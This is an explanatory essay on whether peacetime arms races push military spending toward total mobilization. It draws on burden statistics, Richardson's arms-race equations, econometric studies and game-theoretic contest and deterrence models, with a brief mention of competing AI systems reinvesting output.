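# Whether peacetime arms races escalate toward total economic mobilization

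## What an arms race costs and how the burden is measured

An arms race is competitive arming by rivals, each responding at least partly to the other. Britain and Germany competed in battleships before 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear and most other weapons for some forty years after 1945. Two neighbouring countries that buy more weapons because both have grown richer, or because each fears a third country, are not in an arms race with each other. A rough test is whether one side would buy less if the other did.

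The usual measure of what arms cost a country is the military burden, which is military spending as a share of national output. Recent sources measure output by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Older sources use gross national product (GNP), which differs little from GDP for large countries. The burden is highest under total mobilization, when a country turns most of its output to war, as the main belligerents of 1939–45 did.

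The question is whether a peacetime arms race pushes the burden toward the level of total economic mobilization. Peacetime here means that the rivals are not fighting each other, though they may be fighting someone else. Britain, for example, was at peace with Germany in this sense while it fought the Boers.

One answer is that rivals settle at a moderate burden of a few per cent, and that something unusual has to happen to push it much higher. On this view, each further warship or missile adds less safety than the last, and its price comes out of consumption or investment, so even a frightened government eventually has better uses for the money. The rival can usually match an increase, which reduces the benefit of making one. Taxpayers object to the expense, and a government that expects the rivalry to last for decades has reason to protect the economy that will fund it.

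The other answer is that rivals keep raising military spending until they are exhausted. If losing means conquest, the winner takes whatever the loser kept for its citizens instead of spending on arms, so keeping it was pointless. Each side therefore has reason to spend more as long as doing so lowers its chance of losing. When its rival responds by spending more too, the first side is poorer but no safer than before, and must spend again. This can happen even if neither side wants war, as long as neither can be sure of the other's intentions. The argument gives no reason for spending to stop rising before it reaches the limit of what the two economies can bear.

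Each argument is persuasive on its own. They differ on how much a small increase in armament changes the chance of survival and on what a government gives up to get it, and evidence can bear on both questions.

People now ask the question about artificial intelligence because rival AI systems might be able to reinvest nearly everything they produce in more capacity, without having to tax voters or spend years converting factories. Past arms races are a poor guide to such a race if voters and slow factories kept them moderate, but the restraint may carry over if it came from diminishing returns or from the wish to outlast the rival.

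### Present burdens and wartime peaks

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), puts the world's military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or 2.5 per cent of world GDP, the highest share since 2009. Russia spent an estimated 7.5 per cent of its GDP and Ukraine 40 per cent. These three figures are useful reference points for comparing military burdens. The world figure is an average over countries mostly at peace. Russia is a large state fighting a long war without giving most of its economy to it, and Ukraine is a smaller state fighting for its existence.

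Russia and Ukraine are fighting each other, so neither figure is a peacetime burden. Algeria, at 8.8 per cent, is near the top of the peacetime range. SIPRI attributes Algerian and Moroccan spending largely to tension between the two countries, especially over Western Sahara, so Algeria's may be the heaviest burden of any current arms race, although North Korea, for which there is no usable figure, may carry more. Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan each spent 6.5 per cent. The United States and China, the two largest spenders in absolute terms, spent much smaller shares, at 3.1 per cent and about 1.7 per cent respectively.

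Military spending that is a small share of GDP can still take up a large share of the government's budget. On average, governments spent 6.9 per cent of their budgets on the military in 2025, but the share was 20 per cent in Russia, 25 per cent in Algeria and 63 per cent in Ukraine. Political resistance tends to start with the budget, because that is what ministers fight over. Britain spends only 2.4 per cent of GDP on its military, but it is already cutting foreign aid to pay for a planned increase.

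The burden was an order of magnitude higher in the world wars. *The Economics of World War I* (Broadberry and Harrison 2005) gives government spending as a share of output during the First World War, and the table shows these figures beside military spending in the Second World War.

| Country | 1914–18 peak, all government spending (% of GDP) | 1939–45 peak, military spending (% of national income) |
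|---|---|---|
| Germany | 59 (1917) | 70 (1943) |
| France | 54 (1918) | no figure |
| United Kingdom | 37 (1916–17) | 55 (1943) |
| United States | 17 (1918) | 42 (1943–44) |
| Soviet Union | no figure | 61 (1942–43) |
| Japan | no figure | 76 (1944) |
| Italy | no figure | 23 (1941) |

The two columns measure slightly different things. The first covers all government spending, including schools and courts. The German government was already spending 9.8 per cent of GDP in 1913, so the war itself took closer to half of German output than to three-fifths. The British figure is disputed, and another calculation puts the peak at about 64 per cent. In the second column, the definition of national income varies a little between countries, and Germany's share probably rose to about three-quarters in 1944. These differences do not change the main comparison. Most of the great powers of 1939–45 devoted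 between two-fifths and three-quarters of their output to the war, roughly seventeen to thirty times the world's burden today.

Current rearmament plans look modest on the same scale. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that NATO members spent 2.77 per cent of their GDP on defence in 2025, by the alliance's own count, and have agreed to reach 5 per cent by 2035. Only 3.5 points of that are for troops, weapons and other core spending. In the United States, according to Business Today's *Global military spending hits record $2.89 trillion*, Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, and the president's latest proposal could bring the figure to $1.5 trillion in 2027. Even $1.5 trillion is a little under 5 per cent of American output in 2025.

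SIPRI's April figures are the most recent for the world as a whole. NATO's July 2026 report covers only the alliance. It gives estimates for 2025 and 2026, and the Estonian research centre ICDS (2026) has used it to project spending to 2031.

### Exhaustion has no fixed percentage

The First World War suggests that no particular burden marks the point at which an economy collapses. The American government's share of output peaked at 17 per cent in 1918, when the country had been fighting for little more than a year, an ocean away from the front, and its output was 13 per cent above the 1913 level. The Ottoman state's share was similar, never exceeding 16 to 20 per cent, but Ottoman output had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent by the end of the war.

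Broadberry and Harrison explain the difference mainly by poverty, especially peasant farming. When a poor country mobilized, it took young men and horses off the land, which made food more costly to grow. It also turned its few factories over to the army, so farmers could no longer buy the cloth and metal goods for which they used to sell their grain, and they ate the grain or kept it. Governments then fixed food prices low, which gave farmers even less reason to sell, and the towns went hungry while there was food in the countryside. Richer countries paid their farmers more and got more food. A spiral, if there is one, could therefore exhaust a poor rival at a burden that a rich one could easily sustain, and this difference would not show up in a comparison of percentages alone.

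### How a burden can mislead

The burden is a fraction, and it can rise because the bottom of the fraction has shrunk. Take a country that produces 100 and spends 5 on arms. If a slump cuts production to 80 while the arms budget stays where it was, the burden goes from 5 to 6.25 per cent without the purchase of a single extra rifle. France shows the effect on a grand scale. Government spending there rose from 46 per cent of GDP in 1915 to 54 per cent in 1918, which looks like a mounting effort. But French output fell over the same years from 91 per cent of its 1913 level to 64 per cent. Multiply the two, and the French government had the use of about 42 per cent of a prewar year's output in 1915 and only about 34 per cent in 1918. (The sum is rough, because the shares are at current prices and the output figures at constant ones.)

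Money from abroad also distorts military spending as a share of GDP. Ukraine's military spending of $84.1 billion equalled 40 per cent of its GDP, but its partners paid $52.2 billion into its state budget in the same year. If all of that aid had gone to the military, Ukraine's own contribution would have been about 15 per cent of GDP. The aid supported the whole budget, so the share of its own output that Ukraine gave up lies somewhere between 15 and 40 per cent. An isolated country of that size could not count on such help.

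Prices can also distort the measured burden. In a planned economy the state sets them, and it may price a tank below what it costs to make by supplying arms factories with cheap steel and fuel or by covering their losses under another heading. Suppose an economy's output is worth 100 at true cost and arms make up 15 of it. If the planners price arms at 60 per cent of cost, the accounts show 9 units of arms in an output of 94, so the measured burden falls from 15 per cent to 9.6 even though arms production uses the same labour and materials. This is one reason estimates of the Soviet burden in the Cold War are still in dispute. Price changes can distort the measure even when nobody intends to mislead. During the Second World War, Soviet weapons became cheaper and food more expensive, so the burden at current prices was far below the 61 per cent in the table, which values everything at prewar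 prices.

Published budgets do not show all military spending. Iran's official burden is 2.1 per cent of GDP, on military spending of $7.4 billion, but SIPRI notes that Iran pays for part of its missile and drone programmes outside the budget, often from oil revenue. Every $3.5 billion of hidden spending would add a percentage point to the burden. Around 79 per cent of Russia's published defence budget is now classified, up from 73 per cent a year earlier, so the figure of 7.5 per cent for Russia's burden is an estimate.

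Military spending figures from open governments also have gaps. DW, the German broadcaster, lists Canada among the NATO members that reported spending between 2.00 and 2.05 per cent of GDP for 2025, while SIPRI puts Canada's share at 1.6 per cent. NATO's total for Canada is $5.0 billion higher than SIPRI's, and the alliance has not disclosed what the extra money covers. Adding $5.0 billion to SIPRI's total would raise Canada's share to only about 1.8 per cent of the GDP implied by SIPRI's figures, so part of the gap remains unexplained. Spending targets give governments a motive to count generously, and Italy reportedly tried to count a bridge to Sicily as defence spending.

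The measured burden depends heavily on how military spending is defined. SIPRI counts soldiers' pay and pensions, weapons, operations, military research, military space activities, and paramilitary forces trained and equipped for military operations. It excludes veterans' benefits and civil defence. It counts military aid as the donor's spending, which is why American spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, when Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine after approving $127 billion over the previous three years.

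These errors can change the estimated burden by one or two percentage points, and by much more in a planned economy. They can affect whether a country is counted among the few that have spent over a fifth of output on arms in peacetime, but they are too small for a burden of 3 per cent to be mistaken for total mobilization, or the reverse.

### Rising sums and flat burdens

Reports of arms races usually give military spending as a sum of money, and that sum nearly always rises. China's military spending has risen every year for 31 years, and between 2016 and 2025 it grew by 62 per cent after inflation. But its military burden, the share of GDP spent on the armed forces, was about 1.7 per cent in both 2016 and 2025, because the economy grew about as fast as the military budget. If output had not grown, the same increase in spending would have raised the burden to about 2.8 per cent.

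A country's military burden rises only when its military spending grows faster than its output, and it rises at roughly the difference between the two growth rates. India spent 39 per cent more in 2025 than in 2016, but its burden fell from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent of output. American spending rose by 11 per cent while the burden fell from 3.4 to 3.1 per cent. Poland, by contrast, tripled its spending, and its burden rose from 1.9 to 4.5 per cent.

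A flat burden does little to reassure China's neighbours, because they face the forces themselves, and a 62 per cent rise in spending buys a great deal of force whatever its share of Chinese output. Japan began a build-up in 2022 out of concern about China and North Korea, and its burden has since reached 1.4 per cent, the highest since 1958. Two growing economies can therefore race for decades, each adding weapons in response to the other, while the share of output that goes to arms hardly changes. This is still an arms race, and an expensive one, but it does not move either country toward total mobilization, because the civilian economy grows too and keeps its share.

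World military spending rose by 41 per cent between 2016 and 2025, and the burden, its share of world output, rose from 2.2 to 2.5 per cent. If the burden kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach half of world output in a little over two centuries. The Soviet burden rose from 17 per cent in 1940 to 61 per cent in 1942, and the American burden rose from 2 per cent in 1940 to 42 per cent in 1943. Most of the increase in both countries came after they had entered the war.

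## How each side's arming drives the other's: Richardson's equations

The argument that rivals arm to the point of exhaustion rests on the idea that each side responds to the other's arms increase with one of its own. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to put this idea into equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He published a first version in 1919, but the work found a wide readership only in 1960, seven years after his death. His equations remain a common starting point for studying arms races. They give an exact condition for a runaway race and an exact level at which any other race stops.

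### The two equations

Let x and y be the levels of arms of two countries. The equations describe how fast each level changes over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, dx/dt is the speed at which the first country's arms grow. The term ky is its reaction to the rival, and k is the reaction coefficient. If k is 0.5 a year and the rival has 20 units of arms, fear of the rival adds 10 units a year. The term −ax slows the growth and stands for the expense and weariness of keeping up a large force, and a is the fatigue coefficient. The last term, g, stands for grievances, meaning whatever would make the country arm even against a rival with no weapons, such as a claim to lost territory. If the country is content, g is negative. The second equation has the same form, with l, b and h in place of k, a and g.

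In this model, disarmament lasts only if neither side has a grievance. If both countries scrapped all their weapons, x and y would be zero and the first two terms would vanish, but arms would start growing again at the rates g and h.

Richardson did not fix what x and y measure, which could be budgets, warships or warheads. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) counts this looseness as both the model's strength and its weakness. Richardson took the fatigue coefficient to mean exhaustion through expense, but Smith points out that it could equally be the speed at which a country moves toward the force it wants, or bureaucratic inertia. The interpretation matters for total mobilization because only exhaustion can be expected to get worse as arms take a larger share of output.

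### Where the two countries settle

Arms stop changing when both rates of change are zero, which means that ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. The second of these gives y = (lx + h)/b. Putting that into the first and multiplying through by b gives abx = klx + kh + bg, so the first country's resting level is

x* = (kh + bg)/(ab − kl)

and the second country's, by the same steps, is y* = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl).

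This balance point matters only if the countries move toward it. Suppose the first country permanently raises its arms by one unit for its own reasons. The second country's resting level then rises by l/b, and the first country responds by adding a further k/a times l/b, or kl/ab. Each later round multiplies the increase by kl/ab again. If kl/ab is less than one, the increases shrink and their sum is finite, but if it is more than one, they keep growing and the race escalates without limit. The race is therefore stable when ab exceeds kl, that is, when the product of the two fatigue coefficients is greater than the product of the two reaction coefficients.

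Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, prove the condition. The gap between actual arms and the balance point changes at two rates, −½(a + b) ± ½√((a − b)² + 4kl). Both rates are negative, and the gap closes, only if ab exceeds kl. Because stability depends only on these products, a country that reacts strongly to its rival's arms can have a stable race with one that reacts weakly. For example, if a = b = 1, the race is stable with reaction coefficients of 2 and 0.4.

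Small differences in k can greatly change the outcome, as an example with two identical countries shows. If a = b = 1 and g = h = 1, the formula for the resting level reduces to 1/(1 − k). The table gives each country's arms if both start with none.

| Time | k = l = 0.5 | k = l = 0.9 | k = l = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 190.9 |
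| Resting level | 2 | 10 | none |

With a coefficient of 1.1, the formula gives minus 10, which is not a possible level of arms. Both countries' arms instead keep growing, and their proportional growth rate falls toward 0.1 per unit of time, which means doubling about every seven units. At time 1, this race is hard to distinguish from the one that will level off at 10.

The middle column matters more for total mobilization than the last one, because even a stable race can settle at a very high level. A coefficient of 0.98 is stable but gives a resting level of 50. If the units are percentages of national output, that is the burden of a great power in the Second World War. Strong grievances have the same effect. If g and h are 25 instead of 1, a coefficient of only 0.5 also gives a resting level of 50.

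The outcome also depends on what each government reacts to. In Richardson's main version, it reacts to the rival's whole stock of arms. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* work through his alternative, in which it reacts to the gap between the rival's arms and its own, so ky becomes K(y − x). This adds K to the country's own fatigue coefficient and makes the race stable for any values of the coefficients. In the symmetric example, both countries settle at 1 however strongly they react, because there is no gap between equal rivals. Richardson rejected this version as inadequate because arms races do occur.

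He may have given up on the runaway race too quickly, because a small change brings it back. Suppose each country aims for 1.2 times its rival's force instead of parity. The race between equals becomes unstable once K exceeds five times the fatigue coefficient. The two countries can't both have the lead they want, and the faster they try to get it, the less their own fatigue restrains them.

Beckmann and colleagues study another version of the model, which they find more plausible than the original. In it, each side reacts to increases in the rival's arms and ignores their level. If each side answers an increase with a smaller one, both return to the level they would have kept without a rival.

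### The test on the years before 1914

Richardson tried his equations on the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Because the two alliances were of similar size, he assumed that they had the same reaction coefficient, k, and the same fatigue coefficient, a. He could then add the two equations to get a prediction for the four countries' total spending. Its yearly rise, plotted against the total, should lie on a straight line with slope k − a. A positive slope means the race is unstable.

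The lecture notes report that the total rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. The best line through the four yearly increases has a slope of about 0.73 a year and reaches zero increase at a total of about £195 million. The last column below gives the rise this line implies.

| Years | Average total (£ million) | Actual rise (£ million) | Rise on the line (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
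| 1909–10 | 202.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 1910–11 | 209.9 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| 1911–12 | 226.8 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| 1912–13 | 263.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

The fit is very good. Richardson interpreted the £195 million as the amount of arms spending that goodwill between the alliances, which he measured by their trade, would just have offset. Actual spending in 1909 was about £4 million higher, and by his account this small excess was enough to start the race. Under the same equations, spending would have fallen if it had been below £195 million.

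The line has two free parameters and is fitted to only four points. More seriously, the test uses only the total, so it can't show which country reacted to which. The national budgets are less regular than the total. Germany's budget barely changed between 1909 and 1911, going from £63.1 million to £62.5 million, while those of France and Russia rose. Germany alone then accounted for £27.2 million of the £50.3 million increase in the final year. That could be a delayed reaction, but the straight line is not evidence of one. The total also omits Britain, which was racing Germany at sea.

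The test also gives little evidence of how far the race would have gone. If the excess over £195 million had kept growing at 0.73 a year, the four countries together would have been spending more than £1 billion by 1916. War came first, so nobody can say whether taxpayers would have stopped the race. It was still cheap by wartime standards when it ended, since all German government spending, civil and military, was under a tenth of GDP in 1913.

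### What the equations leave out

The most damaging objection is that steady percentage growth in two countries' arms has several possible causes besides mutual reaction. Smith notes that an arms industry with friends in government can push spending up year after year regardless of what the rival does, and that two countries that both fear a third will arm together. Both produce the same curve as mutual reaction. Some scholars go further. Smith quotes Senghaas, who in 1990 called the action–reaction scheme "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and traced armaments to each country's own domestic imperatives. If he was right, a rival's restraint would do little to slow the growth.

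The equations also have no budget limit. In the unstable case arms rise without end, which no economy can support. Beckmann and colleagues interpret this in two ways. Either the conflict changes its nature at some point, most obviously by turning into war, or both sides reach a ceiling and stay there. A race that stops at the ceiling is total mobilization in peacetime, but the model doesn't explain where the ceiling is, and it reaches that outcome only because it treats fatigue as a fixed proportion of arms. The twentieth per cent of output spent on arms probably hurts a country more than the second did. With a further drag of 0.01 times the square of each country's arms, the runaway race with coefficients of 1.1 levels off at about 16. The equations cannot show whether real fatigue grows this way, which depends on taxes and politics.

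Richardson's equations also leave out deliberate choice. He described them as "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and they are best read as a description of reaction by habit or fear. A government that did stop to think might notice that its own increase will provoke another, or that the next missile is not worth its price. Models with deliberate choice try to include such calculations.

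Most real rivalries involve more than two countries, and Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them would be stable alone. If each country reacts to each of the others with a coefficient of 0.6 and has a fatigue coefficient of 1, any two of them are stable because the product of their reaction coefficients, 0.36, is less than the product of their fatigue coefficients, 1. With all three, each country's combined reaction coefficient is 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue coefficient, so the race escalates without limit. An arms race between two powers could therefore stay moderate until a third joined it.

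### Slow reactions

Richardson's equations assume that governments respond instantly, but real ones need time to notice a build-up, argue about it and build something in return. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, a preprint from May 2026, Faria and Martynyuk work out what happens when every response comes after a fixed lag. They find that stability then requires both ab > kl and a lag shorter than a threshold, which is a third of the value that Hill had calculated earlier. In the symmetric example above, their formula for the threshold reduces to π/(2(1 + k)), so the threshold falls as the rivals react more strongly, from about 1.05 units of time when k is 0.5 to about 0.83 when k is 0.9.

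Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond this threshold peace is impossible even if both sides want it. This conclusion goes well beyond their mathematics, and they don't test it on data. At the threshold, the two countries start to swing in opposite directions, with one above its resting level while the other is below, and then the reverse. These alternating leads may well be dangerous, but they are not a joint climb toward total mobilization.

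The result also assumes that each country responds late to its own arms as well as to its rival's, which is odd because a government usually knows its own spending. If only the reaction to the rival is late, so that the first equation uses the rival's past arms but the country's own present ones, then ab > kl is again enough for stability, however long the lag. Each round of reactions is still smaller than the last, but it comes later. Slow intelligence or slow factories therefore do not by themselves make a stable race of this kind unstable.

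### The statistical record

To test the equations on real countries, researchers usually take two rivals' yearly military spending and check whether changes in each side's spending follow the level of the other's, after allowing for its own past spending. If the rivals are reacting to each other, the coefficient on the other side's spending should be clearly positive. But the researcher must first choose a measure of arms, an exchange rate, a delay in years and a list of other causes to control for, and the result can change with each choice. A negative result may only mean that one of these choices was wrong, while a positive one may mean, as Smith warns, that somebody kept trying specifications until one worked.

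In *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, Dunne and Smith (2007) surveyed this work and found limited evidence that equations of Richardson's kind are stable over time. Smith says most other surveys reach the same conclusion. Dunne and Smith are not surprised, because theory gives little reason to expect the coefficients to stay constant from one decade to the next, and they found that the empirical studies largely confirm that they do not. This weakens any forecast of escalation, because a race with a reaction coefficient of 1.1 explodes only if the coefficient stays there.

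India and Pakistan were the main exception. Their military spending in constant dollars between 1962 and 1997 gave better evidence of a steady action–reaction process than most rivalries have. The relation seemed to break down after 1997, at about the time both countries went nuclear, possibly because they stopped building similar forces. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) questioned whether the frequent missile tests on both sides were evidence of a race, and argued that the two countries were building different forces for different goals. Analysts rely on military spending because it is easy to track, but a nuclear warhead may change what a rival needs far more than its cost suggests. The two countries may therefore have stopped reacting to each other, or they may have kept reacting in ways that spending data do not show.

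Dunne and Smith conclude that a study of two countries cannot ignore their wider strategic setting. For example, an increase in Indian military spending aimed at China would look like noise, or like aggression toward Pakistan, in a model that contained only India and Pakistan.

Studies that pool many countries avoid part of this problem, but they measure only an average response. Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2009) used data on 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. They estimated each country's likelihood of becoming involved in a fatal military dispute, given its neighbours and its relations with them, and then examined how military spending responded to that risk. One additional percentage point of risk was associated with about 3 per cent more spending. A country with a military burden of 3 per cent would therefore increase it to about 3.1 per cent. Even ten additional points of risk would raise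 the burden only to about 4 per cent, if spending kept responding at the same rate.

So governments respond to danger, but on average so weakly that only very great danger would bring them to mobilization. But most of the 165 countries had no rival that threatened to conquer them, and the average could easily hide a few pairs of rivals that reacted much more strongly.

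## How much rivals would spend if they calculated

In later models, unlike Richardson's, each government chooses the arms level that serves it best, knowing that its rival is doing the same. Most of these models are contests, in which each side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, depends on relative arms. The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of arms levels at which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

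### When everything is at stake

The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas developed the kind of contest most favourable to exhaustion. Each side splits its resources between arms and production, everything the sides produce goes into a common pool, and they divide the pool according to their arms. Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, writes this down for any number of rivals. If each of n rivals has resources R, and rival i spends F_i on arms, it ends up with

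U_i = [F_i^r / (F_1^r + … + F_n^r)] × [(R − F_1) + … + (R − F_n)]

The first bracket is the rival's share, and the second is the pool. The exponent r, called decisiveness, measures how much a small lead in arms helps.

To find the equilibrium, suppose that all n rivals spend F and one of them considers spending a unit more. Its share, now 1/n, would rise by r(n − 1)/(n²F). The pool holds n(R − F), so the larger share is worth r(n − 1)(R − F)/(nF). Against this, the pool shrinks by one unit, of which the rival would have received 1/n. Spending stops rising when gain and loss are equal, which means r(n − 1)(R − F) = F, and the share of resources that goes to arms is

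F/R = r(n − 1)/(1 + r(n − 1))

| Decisiveness r | Chance of beating one rival with twice its arms (%) | Burden, two rivals (%) | Burden, three rivals (%) | Burden, ten rivals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 | 9 | 17 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 33 | 50 | 82 |
| 1 | 67 | 50 | 67 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 | 67 | 80 | 95 |

With n rivals, each bears only 1/n of the output it gives up for arms, because the others would have captured the rest. The burden of arming therefore rises with the number of rivals. After they have all armed, they still hold equal shares, but of a much smaller pool.

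Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, survey this literature and interpret decisiveness as the absence of luck. When r is low, chance decides most fights, so extra arms do little to improve a side's odds of winning. The better-armed side nearly always wins when r is high, which gives each side a strong reason to out-arm the other.

Even in this contest the upward spiral stops by itself. Take two rivals with r = 1. If one spends 2 per cent of its resources on arms, the other's best reply is 18 per cent. The best reply to 18 is 42, and to 42 it is just under 50. At 50 per cent each, neither side gains by changing its spending. If one side then spent 100 per cent, the other would do best to cut its own spending to about 41, because so little output would be left to fight over. A calculating rival's reaction is therefore strong when arms are low, zero at the equilibrium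 and negative beyond it, whereas Richardson's reaction coefficient is constant.

Half of output is still far above what real rivals spend in peacetime. Low decisiveness could explain the gap only if it were implausibly low. For two rivals to settle at 3 per cent, r would have to be about 0.03, and doubling one's arms would then raise the chance of winning from 50 to only 50.5 per cent. A better explanation is that a rival can't capture most of what a country produces. If only a fraction of each side's output can be captured, and r = 1, the same algebra gives a burden of half that fraction. Two rivals who each have 6 per cent of output at stake would spend 3 per cent on arms.

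The prize may also be something neither side produces, such as a disputed oilfield. Hausken compares this case with the common pool. Unlike the common pool, a fixed prize puts a ceiling on the race. With r = 1, two rivals would each spend a quarter of the prize's value, and ten rivals would each spend 9 per cent. A newcomer lowers what each of the others spends because it brings no output of its own to fight over.

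### When victory makes the next victory easier

In 1995 Hirshleifer also modelled a harsher case, in which rivals fight over the resources they use to make both goods and arms. A side that gains territory can then support a larger army and use it to gain more. If r is 0.9 and one side devotes a 10 per cent larger share of its resources to arms than the other, it ends up with about 2.4 times as much territory. For two equal rivals the burden is r/(2 − r). That is only 5 per cent when r is 0.1, less than in the common pool, but 82 per cent when r is 0.9, and it approaches 100 per cent as r approaches one.

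Above that point the balance cannot last. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken 2006) describes how fighting and production in Hirshleifer's model abruptly stop coexisting when decisiveness is too high, or when incomes fall below what the rivals need. The paper then reaches the opposite result by treating each side as a group whose members would each rather leave the fighting to the others. This shirking limits the fighting, and the balance survives even when decisiveness is above one. The breakdown, which is the theory's most alarming result, therefore depends on each rival acting as a single body, an assumption that fits a disciplined state better than a loose coalition.

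All these results also assume that the ratio of the two forces decides the outcome. If so, complete disarmament can't last, because a single rifle beats no rifles. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the forces, so one extra rifle adds very little to the chance of winning. According to *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, such a contest can end in peace, submission, insurgency or war. In the common pool, two equal rivals would buy no arms if spending everything against an unarmed opponent gave at most a 73 per cent chance of victory. Few real attackers would face such poor odds, but the example shows that the temptation to start arming depends heavily on how much the first weapons raise the chance of winning.

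### Arms that only have to deter

A contest always ends with the prize divided by force or the threat of it, but real governments can also leave each other alone. Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993) adds that choice. In its model, two states repeatedly decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack, and Powell establishes conditions under which neither ever attacks. Each state then needs only enough arms to make attacking it unattractive, and any further spending is waste.

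Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, examines how much calculating rivals would spend on arms. The main danger in his model is a break-out, in which one side suddenly arms far more than usual and attacks before the other can respond. In the case of two equal states that dispute only each other's survival, with everything measured as a share of one state's yearly output, each state spends *a* on arms in peacetime and keeps 1 − *a*. A state that conquers the other no longer needs arms, so it keeps all of its own output plus a net gain *g*, which is the yearly value of the conquered territory minus the cost of the war. A state that loses gets nothing.

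If the states are patient, a single year's consumption is trivial beside a permanent gain, so a state that breaks out puts everything it has into arms. Let m be offensive advantage, here the weight that an attacker's arms carry relative to a defender's. The attacker wins with probability m/(m + a), and peace holds only if

1 − a ≥ (1 + g) × m/(m + a)

The table applies this condition with a net gain of 0.2. The burdens illustrate the formula and are not estimates for any real pair of countries.

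| Offensive advantage m | Superiority an attacker needs for an even chance | Lowest peaceful burden (%) | Highest peaceful burden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 to 1 | 2.3 | 88 |
| 0.2 | 5 to 1 | 5.4 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 to 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 to 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | none | none |

Every row describes a world that favours the defender, yet the lowest burden that keeps the peace doubles as the offensive advantage rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Above about 0.42, where that burden is 29 per cent, no level of arms keeps the peace.

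The burden rises so fast because of what Fearon calls a feedback loop. Arms deter the rival, but paying for them makes peace less attractive, and a state with less to lose from war is harder to deter. When offensive advantage is 0.4, a burden of 8 per cent would be enough if arms cost nothing. Because they do cost something, once both states pay 8 per cent, each needs about 12 to deter the other. When both pay 12 they need nearly 15, and so on in shrinking steps toward 20. When offensive advantage is 0.5, the steps are 10, 17, 22, 27, 32, 38, 47 and 64 per cent, and the next would take more than everything the country produces. This looks very like the spiral toward total mobilization, but in Fearon's model it happens even though the two governments fully know each other's intentions.

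The lowest peaceful burden depends on the gain from conquest as well as on the technology. With offensive advantage fixed at 0.3, the burden is 4.6 per cent when the net gain is 0.1, 10 per cent when it is 0.2, and 30 per cent when it is 0.4. If conquest would bring a net loss, the required burden is zero, because nobody would attack even an undefended neighbour. Two pairs of rivals with identical weapons could therefore settle at very different burdens if one pair had farmland or oil worth seizing and the other had only service industries that an invasion would ruin.

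The formula also limits what deterrence can cost. Rearranged, the condition for peace is a² − (1 − m)a + gm ≤ 0, and the lowest burden that satisfies it can never exceed (1 − m)/2, which is always less than half of output. If conquest were free and brought in a whole second economy, that burden could reach at most about 41 per cent of output. This is close to the American burden of 1943–44, so the theory doesn't rule out a peacetime burden on the scale of a world war, but the prize would have to be enormous.

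In Fearon's full model, arms also help a state get its way in other disputes, so both sides have a reason to hold more than deterrence requires. They can agree, openly or tacitly, to remove this extra spending, but they must still spend enough on deterrence that neither would gain by breaking out of the agreement.

### War as an escape from the arms bill

The last column of the table shows why very high burdens are rare among calculating rivals. Suppose that offensive advantage is 0.3 and both states spend 70 per cent of output on arms, so each keeps 30 per cent. An all-out attack has only a 30 per cent chance of success, but the winner would have 120 per cent of its present output every year, so attacking is worth 36 per cent on average. A government that cared only about the average would attack, even though it would probably lose, because peace leaves it with only 30 per cent.

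States that foresee a crushing burden may thus go to war rather than bear it. Immanuel Kant described this idea in 1795, as *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe) notes. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2023) study two states that dispute a resource and face the same choice. War is destructive and stops trade, but the winner never has to arm again. A settlement avoids the destruction and keeps trade going, but the two sides have to keep renegotiating it, and they arm to strengthen their bargaining positions.

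Patient rivals may be more likely to fight, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress, because they give more weight to the future arms spending that a victory would save. Economists usually expect patience to favour cooperation, since patient parties also value the benefits of future peace. Under Fearon's condition, fully patient states have no peaceful option at an offensive advantage of 0.5. If they instead value each year at 90 per cent of the one before, and the war itself costs nothing, a burden of 10 per cent keeps the peace. A government that plans to outlast its rival may hold spending down to protect its economy, but in these models it also has a reason to end the rivalry by war.

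So under the theory, a low peacetime burden could mean either that deterrence was cheap or that the rivals went to war before the burden had time to rise. Germany's choices in the late 1930s are an obvious case to examine for the second possibility.

The argument for war assumes that a government cares only about its average outcome, even when it faces a 70 per cent chance of destruction. Garfinkel and Skaperdas list dislike of risk among the reasons rivals settle, along with the destructiveness of war and the gains from trade. A government that fears extinction more than it values conquest is easier to deter and will tolerate a higher burden before it attacks. Peace is therefore possible at both lower and higher burdens than the table suggests.

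### Doves, hawks and deterrents

The outcome depends heavily on whether governments can see a rival's arms before choosing their own, which they can't always do. In Powell's model, states take turns, so each knows the other's arms when it chooses its own. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007), both sides choose simultaneously, then see each other's forces and decide whether to attack. With that change, lasting peace becomes impossible except by coincidence.

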